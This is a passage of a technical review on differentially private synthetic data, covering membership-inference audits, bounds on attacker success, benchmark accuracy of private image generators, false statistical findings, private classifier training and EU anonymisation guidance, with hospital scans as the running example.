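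For images, the results depend on the attack and the generator. *DIME* (2026), which presents a new attack on diffusion models, tested five attacks on models trained on 1,000 celebrity photographs. With DP-SGD, all five did little better than guessing at ε = 1, 4 and 10. The paper calls DP-SGD a complete defence, but five failed attacks can't establish that. The test also put each celebrity's photographs either all in the training set or all in the unused set, so it did not measure how well DP-SGD protects someone who appears in several training photographs.

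Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025), in *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*, found that private diffusion models leaked more about who was in the training data than private GANs did at equal ε. They attribute this to the heavy weight that diffusion training gives to lightly noised images, which magnifies small changes in the network. Their attacks used scores from the trained networks, so an outsider who receives only synthetic images would have less information. The results still suggest that ε alone doesn't determine how much leaks in practice.

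Synthetic text can also leak information about the training data. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model without DP and attacked only the text it generated. Their attacks reached an AUC of 0.71 for film reviews and 0.66 for news articles. A planted text had to appear eight times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the synthetic text as from the model itself.

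The test records that work best for auditing a model can work poorly for auditing its output. A model may memorize a string of unlikely words but almost never write it when asked for a film review. In experiments, test records that began like ordinary reviews and ended with unlikely words worked better. An audit that plants only random strings could therefore miss a leak in the released text.

### From ε to an attacker's chances

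To decide whether ε is small enough, a hospital needs to know what an attacker could do at that value. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, derived one limit on the success of three attacks: finding a description that fits only one person's record, inferring a fact such as a diagnosis, and reconstructing the record. In all three, the attacker knows every other record in the dataset.

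Let b be the attacker's best chance of success before seeing the output. If the hospital knows only ε and δ, the chance afterwards is at most the smaller of

e^ε × b + δ and 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − b)

A single pair of ε and δ describes a procedure only roughly, though. For plain Gaussian noise, a sharper limit is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) + μ)

where Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. The 2026 audit by Ganev and colleagues gives the formula that connects μ to ε and δ:

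δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε × Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

Suppose an attacker has ten scans, knows that exactly one was in the hospital's collection and considers all ten equally likely, so b is 0.1. At ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, μ is about 2. Ten percent of the bell curve lies below −1.28. Adding 2 gives 0.72, and 76 percent of the curve lies below that. The attacker's chance of picking the right scan can therefore rise from 10 percent to 76 percent, but no higher.

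The table compares this with an attacker who starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance. In the last row, the patient has ten scans and the hospital protects each one separately at ε = 1.

| Guarantee | From 10%, ε and δ only | From 10%, Gaussian noise | From 0.01%, ε and δ only | From 0.01%, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 27% | 16% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| ε = 10 | Over 99.9% | 76% | Over 99.9% | 4.3% |
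| Ten scans at ε = 1 each | Over 99.9% | 92% | Over 99.9% | 15% |

In the last row, a patient with ten scans has weaker privacy protection than someone with a single scan at ε = 10, even though the hospital would report ε = 1. For DP-SGD, random sampling changes the shape of the curve, so the accounting software has to calculate it for each training run.

Kulynych and colleagues applied their limit to the state-level release of the 2020 US census, which had ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. A standard calculation from ε and δ puts the worst-case rise in an attacker's chance of success at more than 99 percentage points. A more detailed earlier method gave 73 points, and theirs gives 52. The sharper calculation also lets developers add less noise for the same risk. With the worst-case rise limited to 15 points, it increased the accuracy of a privately trained text classifier from 52 to 70 percent.

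The result depends heavily on the starting chance. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, Kulynych and colleagues find that the census release would barely improve an attacker's accuracy. But guessing "healthy" every time is already right 99.99 percent of the time, so even an attack that identified every patient would improve accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. A hospital worried about exposing those patients should ask how many of them an attacker could find. Kulynych and colleagues also warn that an organization could make a release look safer than it is by assuming an unrealistically low starting chance.

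### Large ε values in image work

Many of the best results for private image generators use ε = 10. Ponomareva and colleagues call such a guarantee almost vacuous in formal terms, but say large diffusion models don't yet give useful results at ε below 1. Kulynych and colleagues point to experiments in which even an ε above 10 prevented practical reconstruction attacks.

Both views are compatible with the table. At ε = 10 under Gaussian noise, an attacker who starts with a one-in-10,000 chance of success has at most a 4.3 percent chance after the release, but one who has already narrowed the search to ten scans might usually succeed. Real attackers seldom know every other record, and so far they have done much worse than the limit allows. A hospital that relies on this gap assumes that nobody will find a better attack, and DP was meant to make that kind of assumption unnecessary.

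Audits can't fully replace a strong guarantee because they only give a lower bound on leakage. Ponomareva and colleagues cite work in which models with the same ε and δ leaked different amounts because of differences in batch size, learning rate or number of steps. So an audit of one generator may not apply to another with the same guarantee. If the hospital audits a released dataset instead of the generator, it also has to audit each new dataset.

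### What differential privacy never promised

A small ε and correct software don't prevent every harm. DP doesn't hide facts about a population, so synthetic X-rays can reveal something about people who were never in the hospital's collection, just as the study of smoking and cancer can for people who weren't in the study. DP also doesn't cover the data used for public pretraining, which the generator might still reproduce.

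A secret that several people share also gets less protection than a secret in one person's records. If five relatives each discuss the same family member's illness in their messages, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each user protects that illness only at ε = 5, by the group rule. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend removing names, addresses and other identifying details before building the generator, in addition to using DP.

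## How well models trained on private synthetic data perform

A hospital can do its privacy accounting correctly and still release synthetic images that are of little use for training a classifier. Researchers usually measure the loss in accuracy by training one classifier on the synthetic images and another on the real ones, then testing both on a separate set of real images. If the first classifies 84 percent of the test scans correctly and the second 90 percent, using synthetic data lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points. Some of that loss may come from the generator's own limitations rather than from the privacy protection, because a generator trained without noise also makes imperfect images.

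### Twelve methods under the same conditions

Published accuracies are hard to compare because researchers use different networks, public images and ways of choosing a classifier. *DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve methods on seven image datasets under matching conditions. Most generators had about 4 million weights, and each produced 60,000 labelled images per dataset. The methods that needed public images mostly used ImageNet. For the main comparison, Gong and colleagues shrank larger images to 32 by 32 pixels.

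The table gives the best accuracy that any of the twelve methods achieved on each collection.

| Private images | Classes | Best at ε = 1 | Best at ε = 10 | Trained on real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 95.6% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 81.7% | 87.3% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 10 | 74.5% | 78.4% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 100 | 15.4% | 33.2% | 74.6% |
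| EuroSAT (satellite photographs) | 10 | 70.7% | 83.6% | 97.5% |
| CelebA (faces, by gender) | 2 | 90.8% | 94.2% | 97.7% |
| Camelyon17 (lymph-node tissue) | 2 | 85.2% | 87.0% | 87.7% |

At ε = 10, training on synthetic rather than real data lowers accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on the digits and 14.7 on CIFAR-10. Even the 1.6-point drop raises the number of mistakes on 10,000 test images from 30 to about 190.

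The loss on tissue was even smaller, at 0.7 points, but the classifier trained on real tissue was a weak baseline. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues had cited a non-private classifier with 96.5 percent accuracy on this collection.

No single method achieved all these results. The next table compares the twelve on an easy collection and a harder one.

| Method | How it works | Digits, ε = 1 | Digits, ε = 10 | CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 10 |
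|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-MERF | Noisy average features | 80.3% | 81.3% | 27.2% | 29.0% |
| DP-NTK | Noisy average features from a neural network | 50.0% | 91.3% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| DP-Kernel | Noise in the training error | 94.0% | 93.6% | 26.4% | 25.1% |
| GS-WGAN | Noisy feedback to a GAN's generator | 72.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 21.3% |
| DP-GAN | GAN with DP-SGD | 92.4% | 92.7% | 26.2% | 30.5% |
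| DPDM | Diffusion model with DP-SGD | 89.2% | 97.7% | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| DP-FETA | DPDM after training on noisy average images | 95.6% | 98.1% | 35.1% | 43.3% |
| PDP-Diffusion | DPDM after public pretraining | 94.5% | 97.4% | 59.3% | 70.1% |
| PrivImage | DPDM after pretraining on selected public images | 94.0% | 97.8% | 74.5% | 78.4% |
| DP-LDM | Private tuning of part of a latent diffusion model | 44.2% | 95.5% | 41.7% | 64.8% |
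| DP-LoRA | Private tuning with LoRA | 82.2% | 97.1% | 64.6% | 77.2% |
| Private Evolution | Noisy votes on a public model's images | 27.9% | 32.7% | 64.6% | 75.3% |

The first seven methods, which use no public images, include the best method for digits, but no classifier trained on their synthetic data labels even half of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Private Evolution does well on the photographs but badly on the digits, so a data holder can't safely choose a method based on its results on a different set of images.

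Two methods from 2026 improve on some of these results. *From Easy to Hard* tested FETA-Pro in the same way and found that it reduces the loss on digits to 2.4 points at ε = 1 and 1.1 at ε = 10. It also raises the best accuracy without public images on faces at ε = 1 from 83.0 to 90.0 percent, almost level with the best pretrained method. It remains far behind the pretrained methods on CIFAR-10.

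The other method, DP-SAPF, tunes selected parts of a public model such as Stable Diffusion. Classifiers trained on its images reach 74.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, below PrivImage's 78.4 percent, but DP-SAPF can produce much larger images. Gong and colleagues report up to 92.1 percent accuracy at ε = 10 on 256-by-256-pixel images of faces, using a version of Stable Diffusion specialized for realistic photographs. The best result in DPImageBench on face images 128 pixels wide was 83.6 percent.

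The DP-SAPF experiments also help separate the accuracy lost to privacy from the accuracy lost by using synthetic data at all. When Gong and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion on CIFAR-10 without privacy, a classifier trained on its images was 82.4 percent accurate, about 11 points below the 93.1 percent that DPImageBench reports for real photographs. DP-SAPF loses another 8 points at ε = 10. The split is approximate because it combines results from two papers.

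### Choosing a classifier without using the test images

Training produces a series of slightly different classifiers, one of which must be chosen for evaluation. The published evaluations of five of the twelve methods used the classifier that scored highest on the real test images. This makes the final score too high, because it partly reflects luck on those particular images. Choosing this way also uses private images without accounting for the privacy loss.

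Gong and colleagues compared two alternatives. The first chooses the classifier that does best on held-out synthetic images, which uses no additional privacy budget. Averaged over the methods and collections, accuracy was 4.48 percentage points lower than with the flawed procedure at ε = 1, and 3.00 points lower at ε = 10. A classifier's accuracy on synthetic images can be a poor predictor of its accuracy on real ones. For DP-Kernel on the satellite photographs, accuracy fell from 48.2 to 27.0 percent at ε = 1.

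The second alternative counts how many real validation images each classifier gets right, adds Laplace noise with scale 1/ε to each count, and picks the classifier with the highest noisy count. The validation images are separate from the generator's training images and the test images. Accuracy was only 1.33 points lower than with the flawed procedure at ε = 1 and 1.12 points lower at ε = 10. Both tables above use this method.

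The noise can explain little of that drop, because with 5,000 validation images and ε = 1, it typically changes a classifier's score by about 0.03 percentage points. Most of the drop probably comes from no longer using the test images to choose the classifier.

A check at the same ε as the generator doesn't increase the total ε if the validation images and the generator's training images come from different people. An outside researcher who receives only the synthetic images needs the hospital's help to use this method. Without that help, the researcher should expect accuracy about 3 points lower on average at ε = 1.

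### What makes the loss larger or smaller

Increasing ε from 1 to 10 raised the best accuracy by 12.9 points on the satellite photographs but only 3.9 on CIFAR-10. It made almost no difference for some methods, such as DP-MERF, whose accuracy on the clothing images was 62.2 percent at both values. DP-MERF adds noise to a fairly short list of average features, so raising ε removes less noise than it would for a method that adds noise to millions of gradient values.

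Such methods have an advantage when ε is very small. At ε = 0.2, DP-Kernel and DP-MERF scored highest on clothing, with 71.2 and 70.6 percent. DP-MERF did better at ε = 0.2 than at 1 or 10, which is a reason not to read much into differences of a few points between single results.

A larger privacy budget doesn't always help DP-SGD. On BloodMNIST, a collection of blood-cell images, *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* found that classifier accuracy with DP-SGD stayed nearly the same as ε rose from 3 to 10. The paper's own method improved over that range, but it uses PAC privacy, a different guarantee.

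With fewer private images, each one takes part in more training steps, so the same ε requires more noise. Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 gives a rough idea of the effect within a class. Both have the same number of photographs of the same size, but CIFAR-100 divides them among 100 classes, which leaves about 450 training images per class instead of 4,500. DP-LoRA's accuracy at ε = 10 falls by 44 points, from 77.2 percent on CIFAR-10 to 33.2 percent on CIFAR-100. Telling 100 classes apart is also harder, but with real images accuracy falls by only 18.5 points.

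Complex images are harder to learn under noise. DPDM, which uses no public images, gets 97.7 percent on digits and 36.8 percent on CIFAR-10, both at ε = 10. Larger images are also harder. For faces, the average accuracy over all the methods fell from 84.0 percent at 32 by 32 pixels to 76.6 at 64 by 64 and 65.6 at 128 by 128. PrivImage dropped from 92.0 to 61.2 percent, about the score of a classifier that always answers "female". Gong and colleagues explain that larger images need more precise gradients, and often more weights or more training steps, all of which make the noise more damaging. They used the same small generator at every size, so a larger one might have done better.

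How much public pretraining helps depends on which images it uses. The next table shows this for PDP-Diffusion on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10. The "closest" images come from the 50 ImageNet classes (out of 1,000) that best match CIFAR-10.

| Images used for pretraining | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (DPDM) | 36.8% |
| A random 5 percent of ImageNet | 53.8% |
| A random 10 percent | 59.5% |
| All of ImageNet | 70.1% |
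| The closest 5 percent and a random 5 percent | 73.7% |
| The closest 5 percent | 78.9% |

The closest 5 percent worked better than the whole collection, and adding unrelated photographs to it reduced accuracy by 5 points. ImageNet has few images that resemble the small grey pictures of clothing in the private data, and pretraining changed accuracy on them from 85.6 to 85.4 percent. Pretraining may therefore help a hospital with an unusual kind of scan much less than it helps on CIFAR-10.

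### When realistic images train a poor classifier

Training classifiers takes time, so many papers rely on FID to judge a generator. FID passes the real and synthetic images through a public network that turns each image into a list of features. It then compares the averages of the two sets and the way their features vary together:

FID = |m − m′|² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½)

Here m and C are the average and covariance matrix of the real images' features, m′ and C′ are those of the synthetic images' features, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

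The formula for Fréchet inception distance (FID) doesn't include labels. If someone swapped the "healthy" and "tumour" labels in a perfect set of synthetic scans, the FID would stay the same, but a classifier trained on the scans would classify those with tumours as healthy.

In the DP-SAPF experiments at ε = 10, the result on lymph-node tissue was less extreme. Both methods used the same version of Stable Diffusion.

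| Method | FID (lower is closer) | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Private Evolution | 55.9 | 50.4% |
| DP-SAPF | 145.0 | 79.9% |

Private Evolution's images were much closer to real tissue by FID, but a classifier trained on them did no better than guessing. Gong and colleagues explain that images from an untuned public model keep its visual quality but may lack the details that distinguish the classes. Private tuning can teach the model some of those details even when the images look worse. At ε = 1, Private Evolution had a slightly worse FID of 62.3 but a much better accuracy of 69.7 percent, so FID can worsen while accuracy improves even within a single method.

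In another example, using satellite photographs at ε = 10, Private Evolution had a better (lower) FID than DPDM, 48.1 compared with 168.8, but classifiers trained on its images were less accurate, at 36.8 percent compared with 72.8 percent. Gong and colleagues found that only 8 percent of Private Evolution's images were close to a real photograph, compared with 61 percent of DPDM's. But Private Evolution's images were more varied, and 69 percent of the real photographs had a close synthetic match, compared with 10 percent for DPDM. In this case, DPDM's narrow set of realistic images trained a better classifier than Private Evolution's varied set of unrealistic ones.

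FID can also change for trivial reasons. Gong and colleagues measured an FID of 95.4 for DP-LoRA's digits at the original 28 by 28 pixels, and 12.1 at 32 by 32. Classifiers trained on the digits were 97.1 percent accurate. Anyone planning to use synthetic images for a particular task should therefore test them on that task.

### Rare classes and small groups

A classifier can have high overall accuracy while failing completely on a rare class. If 10 of 1,000 test scans show a rare tumour, a classifier that misses all ten can still be 99 percent accurate.

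DP-SGD makes this kind of failure more likely. Suppose a generator trains on batches of 4,096 scans, with gradients clipped to length C and noise of 2.85C in any one direction, as in the MNIST generator described earlier. A diagnosis found in 10 percent of scans contributes about 410 gradients to each batch. If they all point the same way, they add up to as much as 410C, and the noise hardly matters. A diagnosis found in 0.1 percent of scans contributes about four gradients, which add up to at most 4C, not much more than the noise.

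Clipping can widen the gap between common and unusual scans. A network that has learned mostly from common scans makes larger errors on unusual ones, so their gradients tend to be longer. Clipping gradients to a maximum length C halves a gradient of length 2C but cuts one of length 20C to a twentieth of its length.

In tables, too, noise affects small groups most. Noise of 30 patients on each count, as in the example with 40 questions, is 1 percent of a group of 3,000 but could erase a group of 30 or double it. In the PATE-GAN tests by Ganev and colleagues, for example, classifiers could not pick out the rare positive cases in the credit records without the exact class counts.

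More careful engineering can reduce these losses but can't remove them. A generator that reliably reproduced a condition found in only one patient would reveal that the patient was in the data, which is what DP is meant to prevent. A hospital can at least measure accuracy separately for each diagnosis and patient group. If these checks use private records, they need noise too, and the noise is largest relative to the results for the smallest groups.

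### Statistical findings that are not there

Noise can also create false patterns. A medical researcher might use a synthetic table to test whether a blood marker is higher in patients with a disease than in those without. A statistical test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two groups were the same. Researchers commonly call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. If the groups don't differ, a valid test gives a significant result at most 5 percent of the time.

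Montoya Perez, Movahedi and colleagues (2024) checked in *Does Differentially Private Synthetic Data Lead to Synthetic Discoveries?* whether this limit still holds on DP synthetic tables. They drew two groups from the same distribution, made synthetic versions with five generators, and ran the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often the first has the higher value. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting, with ε from 0.01 to 10 and up to 20,000 original records.

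In one example with 500 records, the test on the original data showed no sign of a difference (p = 0.90). After the simplest generator added noise to the counts at ε = 0.1, the test on the synthetic data gave p = 0.00002, so a researcher who saw only the synthetic table would have reported a strong effect.

The data in this example had 100 possible values for each of two groups, giving a table of 200 counts. Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 has a scale of 10. Setting negative counts to zero leaves an average of about five invented people per cell, or roughly 1,000 in total, compared with 500 real people. After the program scales the total back to 500, about two-thirds of the rows come from noise. A single large noise value can add many identical people to one group, and the test treats each as independent evidence.

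| Method | When false findings stayed near 5 percent |
|---|---|
| Noisy counts | At ε = 5 and above, or at ε = 1 with 20,000 records |
| Private-PGM | At ε = 5 and above, or at ε = 1 with 20,000 records |
| MWEM (private multiplicative weights) | In none of the settings |
| GAN | In none of the settings |
| Smoothed counts | In all of the settings |
| DP test on the original data | In all of the settings |

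The GAN produced more false findings as ε rose, which means less noise was added, so privacy noise can't be the only cause of its errors. Dividing the data into 100 possible values was a deliberately harsh test because it left many counts at zero or very small. But Montoya Perez and colleagues found the same problem with coarser divisions when they simulated patients with several variables and tried three other common tests.

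In those simulations, tests on the synthetic data often detected real differences more frequently than tests on the original data. The tests on synthetic data were mostly picking up false differences that happened to occur where real ones existed, so a data holder who checks only whether known effects survive could mistake such data for good data.

The smoothed method avoids false findings by making the groups more alike. Instead of adding noise, it draws each synthetic record at random and gives each cell a probability proportional to

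c + 2m/ε

where c is the cell's real count and m is the number of synthetic records. In one experiment, Montoya Perez and colleagues used 20,000 people from a heart-disease dataset, with 24 ranges of body mass index for each of two groups. The 48 cells hold about 417 people each on average. To draw 1,000 synthetic records at ε = 1, the method adds 2,000 to every cell, so about 83 percent of the records come from an even spread that has nothing to do with the patients. At ε = 5 this share is about 49 percent. The test accordingly missed the real difference between the groups at low ε and found it fairly reliably only at ε = 5 and above.

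Montoya Perez and colleagues recommend running DP versions of statistical tests on the original data when researchers know in advance which few tests they need. They ran a DP Mann–Whitney test, designed by other researchers, that uses 65 percent of its ε to estimate the size of the smaller group and the rest for the test result. The test then accounts for the noise when calculating the p-value. On records from 500 prostate cancer patients, it detected the known difference in a blood marker at ε = 1 and above, whereas tests on Private-PGM's synthetic data usually needed ε = 5.

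Each such test uses more of the privacy budget, but a researcher could explore freely on synthetic data and then check only the most important result. Another remedy is noise-aware methods, which treat the privacy noise as an additional source of uncertainty. Ordinary statistical software doesn't do this, so the analyst has to know how the generator added its noise.

### Why data experts hesitate

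Many potential users already worry about such errors. Rosenblatt, Howe and Stoyanovich (2024), in *Are Data Experts Buying into Differentially Private Synthetic Data?*, interviewed 17 people in the United States who work with data in fields such as economics, medicine, education and software. Participants viewed a small medical table, a DP synthetic version of it and charts comparing the two, and discussed whether they would use such data.

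Most of the 17 people did not use DP synthetic data and would consider it only as a last resort. Fourteen were sceptical of existing DP methods, and 14 wanted to check DP results against the real data. Economists doubted that synthetic records would preserve the relationships between variables, and one gave the example of a table containing pregnant men aged 75. Others worried about minority groups and outliers, which can matter a great deal in a drug trial. Some feared that organizations would use DP as a rubber stamp to get around privacy rules.

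They also saw benefits. Thirteen said they needed data that had gone through some privacy protection. Several wanted synthetic data for testing software, or for sharing results between small laboratories that can't exchange patient records. One economist called adoption "a chicken and the egg problem", because nobody will publish with DP synthetic data if others don't.

Participants disagreed about how to check results. A validation server lets researchers submit a program that runs on the confidential data, so they can compare its results with those from the synthetic data. One economist who had run such a server for ten years did not think it would solve the problem, while another doubted that DP would spread until someone developed a workable way to validate results.

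The study is small, and the researchers recruited participants through privacy mailing lists and their own professional contacts. It records opinions about a hypothetical dataset, so it can't show how often DP synthetic data misleads people in practice. But the false findings that Montoya Perez and colleagues measured give some support to the participants' main concern.

Rosenblatt and colleagues recommend that developers test their methods on at least one real problem chosen with the people who would use the data. Standard test datasets are often too clean, with few missing values or rare classes. They also want organizations to publish what evidence they require before accepting a result from differentially private data.

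Their last proposal is to give researchers access in stages. A researcher would start with very noisy synthetic data. After getting promising results and handling the data safely, they could apply for a more accurate version or for the original records. Access to the original records would have to rely on contracts and secure computers, because DP would no longer protect the patients from that researcher.

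## Training the final model privately instead

Researchers who want a single classifier may not need synthetic scans. The hospital can train the classifier on its real scans with DP-SGD, which clips each scan's gradient and adds noise to the sum. It can then release the trained classifier. For one known task, this usually gives higher accuracy than training on synthetic data at the same ε.

A classifier has less to learn than a generator. To detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, it only has to learn the features that distinguish infected lungs from healthy ones. A generator also has to learn the ribs, the heart, the patient's position and how all of these vary together. Learning all this usually takes more weights or training steps, and so more noise.

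### How close private classifiers come to ordinary ones

In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) tested private training on two collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert (224,000 images) and MIMIC-CXR (377,000). They used DP-SGD to fine-tune a network with 72 million weights, already trained on 14 million public photographs. The table gives AUC as a percentage, where random guessing would score 50.

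| X-rays | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Same network without privacy | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 86.3 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 76.4 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 84.0 |

At ε = 8, private training lowered the score by 0.7 points on CheXpert and 1.6 on MIMIC-CXR. The best published classifiers scored higher still, but they used more elaborate designs, such as combining several networks.

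The public photographs showed everyday objects, so private training can work even when no public X-rays are available. Pretraining on images more like X-rays may still help. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) compared several kinds of pretraining for private chest X-ray classifiers and found that the choice of images mattered more than the training objective. One network was pretrained on MIMIC-CXR with DP-SGD, which gave those X-rays their own guarantee of ε = 7.93. The study's guarantees all apply to each X-ray, not to a patient's full set of X-rays.

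Berrada and colleagues also compared accuracy across groups defined by age, sex and race. At ε = 8, the gaps between groups were not systematically larger than in ordinary classifiers, although the results varied more for small groups. The comparison doesn't cover rare diagnoses.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of synthetic image generation, reports the opposite ranking. A classifier trained on CheXpert with DP-SGD at ε = 10 had an AUC of 0.529, barely better than guessing, while one trained on images from a private diffusion model reached 0.677. But the DP-SGD classifier reached only 0.605 at ε = 1,000, where there is far less noise, so noise was probably not its main problem. Berrada and colleagues got a much higher score on the same dataset, which suggests that private training depends heavily on pretraining and careful tuning.

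### Synthetic embeddings against DP-SGD

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings*, challenged the view that synthetic data must be less accurate than private training. Their method generates synthetic embeddings:

1. Use CLIP, a public network, to turn each private photograph into an embedding of 768 numbers.
2. Within each class, find groups of similar embeddings with a private version of k-means, and record a noisy count for each group.
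3. Compute the average embedding in each group and how much each number varies, using clipping and Gaussian noise.
4. Draw synthetic embeddings from bell curves with those averages and variances, taking more from the larger groups.
5. Optionally, let the private embeddings vote for the nearest synthetic ones, as in Private Evolution, and discard those with few noisy votes.

Steps 2, 3 and 5 use the privacy budget. The method doesn't train a network on the private photographs, so it doesn't need to add noise to millions of gradient values. It provably recovers the true groups if they are well separated and follow bell curves, but real photographs may not meet those conditions.

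Zhou and colleagues trained a small two-layer classifier on the synthetic embeddings. They also used a version of Stable Diffusion to turn embeddings into pictures and trained a larger classifier on 50,000 of the pictures. The table gives accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test photographs.

| ε | DP-SGD fine-tuning | Synthetic embeddings | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 96.6% | 89.7% |
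| 2 | 95.4% | 96.8% | 90.2% |
| 4 | 96.1% | 96.9% | 90.5% |
| 8 | 96.6% | 97.0% | 90.6% |

Synthetic embeddings did better than DP-SGD at every ε, but the DP-SGD figures come from De and colleagues' earlier paper, which used a different pretrained network. CLIP can do nearly as well without any of CIFAR-10's training photographs, as Tramèr and colleagues pointed out, so most of the embeddings' accuracy may come from CLIP. That would also explain why accuracy hardly changes as ε rises. A fairer test would be to train the same small classifier on the real CLIP embeddings with DP-SGD. Zhou and colleagues also didn't count the runs they used to choose settings toward the privacy budget.

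Their results on other datasets are inconclusive. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 8, DP-SGD did slightly better, with 81.8 percent against 80.5. On the lymph-node images at ε = 10, synthetic embeddings reached 93.1 percent, compared with 91.1 percent for the best earlier private result. But that earlier result came from a classifier trained on Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' synthetic images, so this isn't a comparison with DP-SGD.

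Synthetic embeddings also lack some of the usual advantages of synthetic data. A radiologist can't look at 768 numbers and label them, and the numbers are useful only to someone working with the same encoder. Synthetic images can serve more purposes, but here classifiers trained on them were 5 to 6 points less accurate than those trained with DP-SGD, and made twice as many mistakes at ε = 1.

The synthetic images were also less useful for visual inspection than classifier accuracy suggests. In a sample of ten synthetic boats, all were recognizable at ε = 8 but only three at ε = 1, even though classifier accuracy fell by less than one point.

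### What synthetic data offers in return

Ponomareva and colleagues argue that synthetic data can be worth the extra difficulty because the data holder incurs the privacy loss only once. This follows from the post-processing theorem, but the practical benefit depends on how many models people want to train.

Zhou and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison. With a total ε of 8, a company could train any number of classifiers on synthetic images, each about 90.6 percent accurate. If it instead used DP-SGD at ε = 1 per classifier, each would be 94.8 percent accurate, but it could train only eight under basic composition, or about 38 if the privacy losses combined like those of plain Gaussian noise.

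Private training therefore looks better for up to a few dozen models. But trial runs count too, so a team that tried 20 settings for one classifier would use more than half of those 38 runs. With synthetic images, the team could test any number of classifier settings.

Ponomareva and colleagues' other points are mostly practical. They argue that being able to inspect and label the data should help engineers find mistakes, but they don't quantify the gain in accuracy. The unrecognizable boats suggest that the benefit may be small at low ε. Inspection can also mislead engineers, because a fault in a synthetic image may come from the generator rather than the private data.

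A clearer advantage of synthetic data is that models can be trained on it with ordinary software. DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for every example, which most software doesn't readily provide. Someone usually still has to train the generator this way, so the advantage grows with the number of models trained afterwards. *Generating synthetic data with differentially private LLM inference* (Bie and Syed, 2025) adds that DP complicates training systems shared by many teams in a company. With synthetic data, only the team that makes the data has to handle DP.

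Some empirical evidence supports locking away or erasing the generator. Meeus and colleagues found that planted texts were harder to detect from the output of a language model trained without DP than from the model itself. However, restricting access to the generator doesn't change the formal ε.

### A hospital sharing thousands of scans

Suppose a hospital wants outside researchers to study several thousand scans, but the researchers don't yet know what questions they will ask. DP synthetic data suits this case best, because they can explore it, write software for it and compare many models. Once they settle on a question, the hospital can train the final classifier on the real scans with DP-SGD and add the privacy loss from that training to the total.

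A few thousand scans may be too few to fine-tune a large generator privately, but the hospital could publish noisy averages of the scans' embeddings and generate synthetic data from those. Suppose each embedding has 768 numbers and a length of at most 1. At ε just under 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise on the average of 2,000 scans would have a length of about 0.07, which is tolerable. For a rare diagnosis with 50 scans, the noise would have a length of about 2.7, far longer than the average itself.

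*FedDP-PALD* (2026) tried a similar approach on medical images. A classifier trained on samples from a private mixture had an AUC of 0.944. When a diffusion model learned from those samples and generated new ones, the AUC fell to 0.882. As with the CIFAR-10 images, the extra step lost useful information. According to the study, one classifier had 88 false positives, so its results would need review before clinical use.

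Leaving out DP can give better images. In *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026), synthetic scans made without DP gave an AUC of 0.862, against 0.872 for real scans. The researchers searched 38,000 slices for copies of patients' scans instead of using DP. They argue that DP usually harms image quality, and that training the generator privately would not protect the scans later used to guide it. The second objection applies only to noise added during training. A hospital could also add noise to what it takes from the guiding scans, much as Zhou and colleagues do with their embeddings.

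Searching for copies protects privacy less than DP does. *CheXGenBench* (2025), a benchmark for synthetic chest X-rays, scored how easily software could link images to patients. Real X-rays averaged 0.59, while images from two generators without DP averaged 0.551 and 0.572, so replacing real X-rays with synthetic ones hardly reduced the measured risk.

The hospital should expect to lose more accuracy with DP than Gong and colleagues measured on a dataset of lymph-node tissue images. That dataset has about 300,000 training images and only two classes, while the hospital has a few thousand varied scans.

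### Whether EU law treats synthetic scans as anonymous

A European hospital also has to decide whether synthetic scans are still personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data, so researchers could use and share anonymous scans much more freely. Ponomareva and colleagues say people can treat DP synthetic data as fully anonymous if ε is suitable and audits support it, but EU law doesn't automatically classify such data as anonymous.

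In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. The draft treats data as anonymous when the chance of identifying anyone is insignificant in practice, even if it isn't zero. The same data can be anonymous for one organization but not for another. In one example, a hospital sends patient records without direct identifiers to an independent research institute. Whether the records are anonymous for the institute depends on what the institute could find out. They can remain personal data for the hospital even if they are anonymous for the institute.

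The guidelines set three tests. The data should not contain a combination of details unique to one person, nobody should be able to link it to other records about a person, and nobody should be able to infer anything specific and meaningful about someone from it. The guidelines mention synthetic data under the last test because someone could combine it with what they already know about a patient to infer something new. Failing a test requires further analysis and isn't conclusive by itself.

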